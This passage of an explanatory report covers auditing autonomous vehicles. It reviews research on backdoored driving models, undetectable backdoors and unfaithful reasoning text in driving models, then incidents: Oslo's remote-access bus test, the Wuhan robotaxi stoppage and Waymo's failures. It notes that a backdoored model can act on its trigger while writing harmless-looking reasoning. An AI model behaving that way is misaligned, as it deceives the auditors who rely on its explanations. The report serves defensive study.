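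The published success rates of all these methods deserve caution. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% of the papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it, or reported its computing time or memory use, which an operator would need to know before putting it in a car. In more than 3,000 experiments that Abad and colleagues ran themselves, the defences performed substantially worse on harder images and against stealthier attacks. Part of this criticism also applies to VillainNet, which used CIFAR-10 and a plain coloured square.

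### Backdoors that no practical inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that better tools will not solve the whole problem. Its two main results differ in what the defender can see.

In the first case, the defender can only run the model and look at its answers. An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which software also uses to check who issued an update. No efficient procedure, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows, can then find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures.

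The second result is more troubling for auditors because it holds even when the defender has the complete model and its training data. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses, yet no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one built on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. The first proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and the second assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

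The second proof means that an auditor cannot certify a supplier's model as clean merely because a thorough inspection found nothing. The proof does not extend to the deep networks that drive cars, and it does not show that every backdoor is undetectable.

Some protection remains possible without detection, and Goldwasser and colleagues go through the options:

- The customer can demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training correctly, and can provide the random numbers itself. This adds a lot of computing work. It also suits a supplier that only rents out computers much better than one that designs the model.
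- The customer can retrain the model a little, but the signature-based backdoor can survive this.
- The customer can add random noise to each input to drown out the trigger. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

The theorem and Kaneko's result are compatible because they concern attackers with different powers. Kaneko's attacker can influence only the labels, while Goldwasser's controls the randomness used in training or the finished model. This gives a robotaxi company a practical reason to do its own training, because a labelling contractor has less room to plant a backdoor that nobody can reconstruct than a supplier of finished networks does.

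### Models that drive from sensors to path

Most of this work concerns classifiers, but driving companies increasingly train a single model to turn sensor data into a path or control commands. The trigger for such a model can be the movements of other cars instead of an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used movements such as two vehicles passing the driverless car at the same moment. They assumed that the attacker works for an outside firm that labels driving data, and developers widely use such firms.

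In a simulator, the trigger manoeuvre made the main backdoored agent turn sharply or brake, and it never completed its route. Without the trigger, it did about as well as a clean agent on the easy and medium maps and somewhat worse on the hard one. Manoeuvres that resembled the trigger mostly had no effect, so a tester could try something similar and still miss the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues found that the usual defences did not apply, because they look for fixed patterns in images. Smoothing the recorded movements before training cut the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the planted action was braking, but had no effect when it was a turn. Another defence, which limits how much any one example can influence training, did not reduce failures. The simulator gave these agents clean summaries of their surroundings, so the results may not carry over to a car that has to interpret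 its own sensor data.

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts the next few moments of video so that a planner can act on the prediction. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet. In 86% of test cases where the rider was visible in every input frame, the model predicted a road without the rider and the planner chose to keep going. Normal measures of video quality and path accuracy stayed close to those of a clean model. The tests used recorded drives with the rider edited in, and no car acted on the plans.

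*BadDreamer* suggests a simple check. The car's cameras soon record what happened, so an operator could compare each prediction with the footage and flag every road user who vanished only from the prediction. This would come too late for the first victim, but the operator could then stop the rest of the fleet. *When the World Lies* (2026), another study of backdoored world models, considers repairing the model before use and filtering suspicious inputs during use, both without the defender having seen the trigger.

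### Whether a model's written reasoning can serve as evidence

Some newer driving models generate a short explanation before they choose a path, such as that the car will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. If this text faithfully described the decision, an auditor could search for bad reasons in the explanations from millions of drives.

Driving models' explanations of their own paths are not yet reliable enough for auditing. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 explanations, each with its path, from Nvidia's open driving model Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, 43 of them for making claims about the scene that the camera images did not support. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path. The team chose its scenes for variety, so these are not failure rates for everyday driving.

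In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written explanation influences its planned path. They changed the meaning of the explanation, left the camera images alone and measured how far the path moved, after subtracting the effect of rewording that kept the meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently of the four models tested, but even its path moved at most 19% as far as it did when the cameras were blanked out.

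They also checked whether the path ended on the side that the text had announced. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This check may undercount matches, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks worked better when they accounted for the car's position in its lane.

AutoVLA, another of the four models, went to the side its text announced in 187 of 202 scenes. But in the same set of scenes, changing the meaning of the text moved the path at most 8% as much as blanking the camera did. An explanation can evidently describe a path well without having caused it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that in some designs the text could not have caused the path, because the model produces the two separately from the same visual information.

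The evidence is mixed. Yu and colleagues cite VLADriveBench, an evaluation that found Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does shape its actions. This is compatible with the real but modest influence that Manalu and colleagues roughly measured, but it does not show that the model understands the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene were affecting the car and what would happen if they changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Accurate answers also did not correlate with accurate paths, so an auditor cannot infer one from the other.

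Developers can train a model so that its text and path agree more often. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward for explanations that make the model more confident in its own path. Such a reward does not depend on whether the path is right, so the text and path could agree and both be wrong.

A model's explanation is even weaker evidence when the behaviour was planted. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that a poisoned language model can act on its backdoor while writing harmless-looking reasoning, so clean explanations cannot show that a model is free of backdoors. A mismatch between the explanation and the path is more informative. Among the reliable explanations, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. An operator could use mismatches to decide which drives to examine first, though Yu and colleagues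 warn that false alarms are common and that some unsafe paths match their explanations perfectly.

### Backdoors in deployed fleets

Nobody has publicly reported finding a planted backdoor in a deployed driverless fleet. In all the experiments above, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in classifiers, language models, simulated agents or models running on recorded data. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders generally cannot run these methods on an operator's models.

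An operator looking for a backdoor could start by searching its driving logs for moments when a car did something dangerous for no apparent reason, then check whether those moments shared an object, place or traffic pattern. If they did, the recordings might supply the triggered examples that the methods of Kaneko and of Ahlers and colleagues require.

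## Oslo's bus test: looking for remote control by the manufacturer

In August 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, took two electric buses into a mine to test what their manufacturers could do to them remotely. Ruter was looking for remote capabilities rather than harmful behaviour already planted in the software. A manufacturer that can update a vehicle's software remotely can add such behaviour after an auditor has checked the vehicle. The buses had human drivers, but driverless fleets raise the same question of who can reach the controls from outside.

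### Two buses inside a mountain

A photo caption in Newsday dates the test to 14 August. Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses* reported that the test, called "Lion Cage", took place in a mine at Franzefoss in Sandvika, west of Oslo. The rock blocked mobile and other outside signals, so the testers could control which signals reached each bus. The two buses were a brand-new model from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands.

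The first of two questions in Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* was whether the cameras on board could send pictures out. They could not, because they had no internet connection.

The second question was whether the manufacturer, Yutong, could reach the controls. Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. The connection used the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, and reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, though Yutong could not drive it. Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, said the Norwegian advisers' findings showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus (Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback*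 (2025)).

EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* pointed out that Ruter described a way to reach the power system but reported no actual shutdown. Ruter's chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, told the newspaper Aftenposten that the results were not as bad as he had feared.

The experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese software-update platform whose customers include Yutong. They reported these to the provider, and Ruter says the problem has since been dealt with. This finding received less attention than the SIM card, but it is at least as relevant to a driverless fleet, because an intruder who breaks into an update platform may be able to use the manufacturer's access without the manufacturer knowing.

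The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates. *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, an article in the German trade magazine Nahverkehrs-praxis, asked why Ruter had not tested a modern European bus with online functions. The objection is fair, because comparing a connected bus with an unconnected one cannot show whether Chinese buses are more exposed than new European ones. The advisers themselves said that the problem affects all vehicles with this kind of electronics.

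The connection itself was not a secret either. Yutong's telematics system, which exchanges data with the bus remotely, had just won an award at a trade fair in Brussels. Ruter learned from the test how far into the vehicle the connection reached.

### Yutong's reply

Yutong called the findings "technically impossible", according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS. The company said that the update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that updates affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

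In statements that Nahverkehrs-praxis quotes, Yutong added that it notifies customers of each update and installs it only after they agree. It pointed to its certificate under UN Regulation 156, the international rule on vehicle software updates. It also said a worried customer could remove the SIM card and the bus would still run normally.

Part of this reply is consistent with the test, since Ruter never said Yutong could steer the bus or apply its brakes. But a bus without power can't propel itself, so the two companies disagree about whether an outside signal could stop it. Attempting a remote shutdown in front of witnesses would probably settle this.

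Yutong's promise to ask for consent before an update is only a statement of intent unless something in the bus blocks the update until the customer agrees. A customer who does agree is still relying on Yutong's own description of what the update contains.

### Access is not misuse

Ruter found that the manufacturer could access the buses remotely, but stressed that it had found no evidence of misuse. ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* notes that the manufacturer has legitimate access to the battery and power systems for maintenance. An engineer fixing a battery fault remotely needs much the same access as a saboteur. Access for updates has an obvious innocent purpose, unlike Volkswagen's test-recognition code.

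Britain reached a similar position. RSIS reports that its investigation concluded in January 2026 that someone could technically disable the buses remotely, but found no evidence of sabotage. British operators remained free to buy them.

The Norwegian transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch a cyberattack on Chinese vehicle brands, according to its 2026 consultation paper on bus purchasing, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*. Yutong has a commercial reason to avoid such an attack. In 2025 it sold 17,149 buses abroad and earned more from them than from its sales in China.

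However, intentions can change before the buses are replaced. The ministry does not rule out a digital attack on Norwegian buses, wherever they were made, and expects the risk to grow if relations between countries worsen. In a crisis, Norway would need the same buses to evacuate civilians and move soldiers. RSIS adds that a government might get what it wants just by threatening to disable them. An operator planning for a crisis therefore has to consider what the manufacturer could do, even if nobody has reason to suspect the manufacturer today.

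### Isolating the bus and inspecting its updates

Ruter said it expected to isolate the Yutong bus easily, because only one route connected the bus's critical functions to the outside world. Ruter was also developing firewalls to keep control local and planned stricter security requirements for future purchases.

The most interesting remedy for other fleets is to delay incoming signals, so that Ruter could examine an update before it reached the bus. How much the examination reveals depends on whether anyone at Ruter can read the update. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, explain that the manufacturer controls the update process, encrypts it and protects it as intellectual property. Arild Tjomsland writes as an insider, having worked on the Lion Cage project.

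An operator that cannot read an update can still record when it arrived and which buses were due to receive it, then install it on a single bus and watch for trouble. This should catch a faulty update that disables the vehicle at once. It would miss an instruction that waits for a particular date, just as ordinary tests miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears. To examine the contents, the operator needs the manufacturer's cooperation, which is easiest to obtain before signing the purchase contract. Holding updates back for checks also delays urgent security repairs.

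Public debate in Norway soon settled on the simpler idea of removing the SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland object that the test never demonstrated this. The testers only suggested isolating the communication module that holds the card. Outside signals can also reach a modern vehicle through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite links, and a chip hidden in the electronics can serve as a SIM card. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ruter, which claimed a single route only for the critical functions of the bus it tested, but an operator should not assume the same of another model. Further tests were due in autumn 2026.

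Singapore avoids wireless updates on its public buses. Its acting transport minister told parliament in January 2026 that authorised staff must be on site and use a wired connection to change the software, according to RSIS. This closes the wireless update route, but staff have to visit every bus and could still load a harmful file by cable.

### Why driverless vehicles will be harder to isolate

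Ruter compares the functions of its current buses to those of a car from 2016. It expects the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and later drive themselves, and wants protections in place before then.

Breivik and Tjomsland describe driver assistance as a layer of software between the driver and the vehicle that only the manufacturer controls. One example is a speed limiter that relies on satellite positioning. In a driverless vehicle, an outsider who can change the software may be able to do far more than cut the power.

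Disconnecting a robotaxi from the mobile network is also less practical than disconnecting one of Ruter's buses, because the robotaxi loses its remote assistance while the bus still has a driver who can continue the route. China will legally require any new vehicle that has driver assistance to support remote management and continuous safety monitoring, as Kong (2026) reports in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*.

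Ruter could run its test because it was a customer that had the vehicles and whose interests differed from the manufacturer's. Waymo develops the driving software for its own fleet, so there is no separate buyer to run such a test. A regulator or a city would have to do it, and would first need the legal right to borrow a car. Ruter may soon face the harder problem of auditing self-driving vehicles. In August 2026 it exhibited a self-driving Volkswagen minibus (Viseth, 2026, *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa*).

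### What operators and governments did in 2026

Movia had 469 Chinese-made buses on its routes, 262 of them from Yutong (Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*). In September 2026 it released an assessment by the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. Yutong scored 100% for its documentation on software updates. But EY worked from questionnaires and documents, as EconoTimes reports, and did not test any buses. Its assessment is therefore weak evidence on whether Ruter's technical finding was right.

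Movia said it would seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and the reporting of security incidents. It kept using Chinese buses. In 2025 it had estimated that choosing European ones in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year. In autumn 2026 the bus company Nobina was taking delivery of 304 buses from the Chinese manufacturer BYD, 137 of them for Movia's area. *Danmarkshistoriens største busordre under levering* (De Laine, 2026) describes this as the largest bus order in Danish history.

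In Norway the debate moved towards limits by country of origin. By August 2026, 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses came from China and Oslo had another 76 on order, according to Tu.no's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. Members of parliament had proposed a halt to purchases of critical infrastructure, including Chinese buses, from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation (Stortinget's *Innst. 186 S*). The government did not go that far. Its consultation, open until 19 November 2026, proposed three things:

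- Guidance would advise public buyers to take a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway has security cooperation, and to spread orders over several manufacturers.
- Buyers could depart from the zero-emission requirement for city buses where security made this necessary.
- The ministry asked whether it should also set a maximum share for buses from other countries.

Spreading orders among several manufacturers limits how many buses one attack or accident can disable, largely regardless of who the manufacturers are. The national road authority estimates that, without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses will come from countries outside Norway's security cooperation by 2033. If most of them came from one supplier, a single attack on that supplier could disable a large part of the national fleet. An accident can also stop many vehicles at once, as happened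 to about a hundred robotaxis in Wuhan in March 2026.

### The American ban by origin

The United States has chosen a ban for cars. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued its rule on connected vehicles in January 2025. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* gives the reason: China or Russia may compel companies to share data or allow remote access to vehicles in the United States. The rule covers two kinds of technology, the systems through which a vehicle communicates with the outside world and the software of an ADS. It has three main prohibitions:

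- From model year 2027, manufacturers with sufficient ties to China or Russia may not sell connected vehicles in the United States, even if they build them there.
- From the same model year, nobody may import or sell vehicles with connectivity or ADS software from companies with such ties.
- From model year 2030, the ban extends to connectivity hardware. For parts without a model year, it starts on 1 January 2029.

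The rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) and exempts those already on the road. BIS left commercial vehicles for a separate rule (Fortnam, 2025, *BIS makes flurry of changes to Chinese, Russian connected vehicle ban*), so the current rule does not cover a full-size city bus like the one in Ruter's test.

DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) explains that software finished before 17 March 2026 is also exempt, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction maintains or alters it afterwards. This exemption makes sense if the main worry is continuing access, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor planted before that date.

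The software restrictions are now in force and have affected American companies as well as Chinese ones. Ford asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China and has sold in the United States for years (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026). *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still listed Ford among the applicants on 1 December. A bill in Congress would add ownership thresholds, which could also affect carmakers with headquarters outside China (Yu, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, 2026).

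The main advantage of banning buses from certain countries is that nobody has to find the hidden behaviour, which matters because some backdoors can escape any practical inspection. Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) argues similarly that software weaknesses are hard to uncover and that buses stay in service for years after purchase. It therefore wants to limit the share of such buses whatever its continuing technical studies find.

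But a ban by origin would not have stopped Volkswagen's defeat device, and it would not stop an intruder who breaks into an American company's update server. The Norwegian ministry accepts that modern buses in general have these weaknesses, and that buses from friendly countries may contain parts from elsewhere. An inspection like Ruter's can find an open route for remote access in a vehicle of any make, though the result applies only to the model and software version inspected.

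Under the American rule, most manufacturers only have to certify where their software came from and keep the supporting documents. A company like Ford that seeks an exception for a prohibited vehicle faces technical scrutiny. It must describe the software, provide material such as threat assessments, and propose controls to reduce the risk. BIS can then attach conditions to its approval.

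## Wuhan, March 2026: about a hundred robotaxis stop at once

On the evening of Tuesday 31 March 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. No evidence has emerged of a deliberate shutdown, the danger Ruter had in mind when it tested its buses. If the explanation in the Chinese press is right, each car responded to a lost connection as its designers intended, and the harm came from so many cars stopping at once.

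### The evening of 31 March

Wuhan police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that the cars stood on main roads and elevated expressways, some in the fast lane, with their hazard lights flashing.

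Nobody has published an exact count. A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) put the number at 100 or more. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that a later safety review took hundreds of Baidu's robotaxis off Wuhan's streets, so the cars that stopped were probably only part of the local fleet. It is unclear whether the other cars kept driving or were off the road that evening.

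Passengers could open the doors, but some did not dare to step out into fast traffic. Their experiences with the emergency buttons varied:

- One passenger reached an agent within seconds, heard that there was a network fault, and got out and walked away, FintecDaily reports.
- Another said the system cut off every call from the button. Customer service answered only after more than 20 phone calls (ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)).
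- A 26-year-old livestreamer got through after more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes, and the agent advised staying in the car. After an hour the passenger called the police, who found someone to drive the car to safety (Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026)).
- Lu Guanggu spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. Lu told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system finally responded.

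Ifeng also reports several rear-end collisions involving drivers who could not avoid the stopped cars, and Wang mentions videos of such collisions. Early the next morning, the police said that nobody had been hurt, that a system failure was the likely cause and that they were still investigating.

### The reported cause

According to ifeng, which names no source for this, the cars lost contact with Apollo Go's cloud platform, the central computers that support the fleet. This triggered the "minimal risk strategy", the procedure that brings a car to its minimal risk condition. In Wuhan, the procedure stopped each car where it was.

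Other evidence supports the same explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was a more likely cause of a simultaneous stop than a fault in the driving software. An automated message in Lu's car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car later moved again, which suggests its basic driving functions still worked.

Press reports of a lost connection are therefore plausible, but neither the police nor Baidu has confirmed them. Nobody has publicly explained what might have broken the connection. A server crash, a mobile network failure, a bad update or an attack could have caused it.

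Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the findings of its investigation. In late July The Star reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, and by early September Apollo Go had still not explained the fault or its repairs, according to FintecDaily. Smaller failures had happened in Wuhan before. In July 2024 several Apollo Go cars stalled and caused traffic jams, and a map fault interrupted the service that August.

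### Why a safe stop for one car is dangerous for a fleet

If a single car loses its connection, stopping is defensible. The car can no longer get remote assistance, and a stationary car with flashing lights is usually less dangerous than one that keeps driving and meets a situation it cannot handle. Other drivers go around it, and a recovery crew soon moves it.

Suppose, however, that an operator has only ten crews, and each needs 30 minutes to reach a car and move it. One stranded car is cleared in half an hour, but if 100 cars stop at once, clearing them all takes five hours. In practice it could take longer, because the stopped cars hold up the crews. Remote assistance would normally free many of the cars without a crew, but it needs the connection that has failed. The Korean newspaper ETNews, in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), cites a similar analysis from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr,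 which says that a safe stop may be correct for one vehicle but still endanger a city's traffic when dozens of vehicles stop together.

Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. The "Level 4" label is for systems that never need a human to take over within their stated conditions. Smith holds that a system arguably does not deserve that label if it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

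A car could instead use its own map and sensors to drive to the nearest safe stopping place. This carries some risk, since the car would have no remote help on the way, but it would keep most of the fleet out of the traffic lanes.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had a similar failure three months earlier, although its connection to the cars apparently kept working. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that they may go and wait until someone answers.

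Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals failed at about noon, and for some hours the cars operated without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

The sudden change is typical of an overloaded queue. Suppose 70 assistants each handle one request a minute. At 60 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 80, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant. Smith adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral further. Photographs showed Waymo cars blocking one another, so freeing one could depend on moving another first.

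According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and there were 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority.

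*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, because refusing new passengers does not clear cars that are already stuck.

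The hotline had already failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

### What Waymo disclosed and changed

Three days after the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledged the backlog and said the cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but it did not say how many cars had stalled. At a conference before the commission on 9 January, Waymo still declined to give the number (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). Waymo released the figures three weeks later but still claimed that such data in its quarterly reports are confidential. San Francisco therefore cannot see where the cars stopped or for how long. At a city hearing in March,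 Waymo apologised but would not reveal its ratio of remote operators to cars.

Waymo says it has made two main technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act earlier. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. Waymo has also since given hotline staff more training. The technical changes deal directly with dark traffic lights, but an earthquake or a flood could produce a surge of different questions. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking, which is hard to reconcile with a 40-minute ambulance delay.

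### Testing the fleet as a whole

A test of one Apollo Go car could have shown that it stops in its lane without a connection, but not that customer service and recovery crews would be overwhelmed. Similarly, a single Waymo car at a dark traffic signal would have asked for confirmation, received it promptly and passed.

Repeating the test on many cars separately does not help, because their failures are not independent. If each of 100 cars lost contact 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance that all of them had lost it at a given moment would be 1 in 10^200. But if all 100 depend on one server that fails for an hour each year, they will all lose contact at once for that hour.

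An operator can test for such failures by causing them under controlled conditions. It could cut the connection to ten empty cars in a closed yard, then to larger groups on quiet streets at night, with crews standing by. The operator should record where the cars stop, whether the emergency buttons work and how long recovery takes. It can then use the recovery time per car to estimate roughly how long a larger stoppage would take to clear. To test for an overload like San Francisco's, the operator could send its remote assistants simulated requests at ten times the normal rate, which wouldn't block any streets.

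SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows. Companies would have to test these plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, if asked, on the road. The exercises would also cover the hotline and the dispatchers, which a company's private test could leave out.

Limits on shared services would reduce the damage even from a fault that no test found. An operator with 1,000 cars could divide them into ten groups of 100, each with its own server, so that one server failure stops at most 100 cars. This works only if the groups don't share something else, such as a login service or a mobile network.

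Cars in a fleet can also share staff. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, which require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for up to three cars with approval. The operator must also send someone to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Even if all 70 had been on duty and Waymo had no cars elsewhere, that would be roughly one for every 12 cars that drove in the blackout area. The comparison with Shanghai is loose, because Waymo's assistants answer occasional questions and do not supervise each car. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineering professor Missy Cummings argues that the outage shows a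 need to regulate remote assistance.

Operators can also protect a fleet by staging updates, which means sending new software to a few cars before the rest, and they can introduce server changes the same way. But a small trial can miss problems that appear only at scale. If a change makes each car send staff one more request an hour, it looks harmless in 20 cars but may overwhelm the staff when 2,000 cars have it. The cause of the Wuhan stoppage has not been published, so nobody can say whether staging would have prevented it.

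### What followed in China

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking orders across Wuhan. That month, three national agencies told cities with robotaxis to review their own safety, and China stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The pause prevented all companies, including Baidu's competitors, from adding robotaxis, starting new trials or entering other cities. The review finished in late June, and some cities had begun issuing permits again by late July.

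In early August residents could again book Apollo Go rides in three outer districts of Wuhan, though some users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. The return was still incomplete in November. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports, citing local authorities, that Apollo Go was testing on roads in the city's development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

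No person or company has publicly taken the blame. Apollo Go offered Lu the ride for free, one more free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each. A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August, would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while automated driving is active, unless it proved that the system was not involved. The draft would also let authorities suspend a system that poses a road safety risk.

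Chinese regulators approved the country's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 4 systems or with Level 3 systems, which still need a driver ready to take over. A clause in the draft submitted for approval in June bears directly on the Wuhan stoppage. According to Ifeng, it requires the system to respond reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids leaving the problem to remote staff.

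TechNode reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance. According to the industry ministry's summary, republished in Zhitongcaijing's *The mandatory national standard "Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving Systems"* (2026), the standard specifies when and how a car must carry out its minimal risk strategy. The summary does not repeat the June clause, so the final wording may differ.

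To check compliance, inspectors will assess the manufacturer's safety management and safety file, and independent laboratories will run track, road and simulation tests. The ministry's summary doesn't mention a test in which many cars lose their connection at once. Unless regulators ask for one, a manufacturer could show that a single car handles a lost connection well on its own without showing how long its staff would need to rescue a hundred stopped cars.

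## Waymo and school buses: a repeated failure found by other people's cameras

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Each offence looked like one car driving badly, unlike the stoppage in Wuhan, which everyone on the road could see. A television report and cameras on the buses exposed the pattern. Waymo corrected its software and issued a recall, but most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after the correction.

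When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm, called the stop arm. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

### From one video to a pattern

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta, on the right of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. The local station WXIA-TV aired a video of it (Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses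 in Austin*.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, citing media reports. Its opening document lists one incident and no reports from the manufacturer. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

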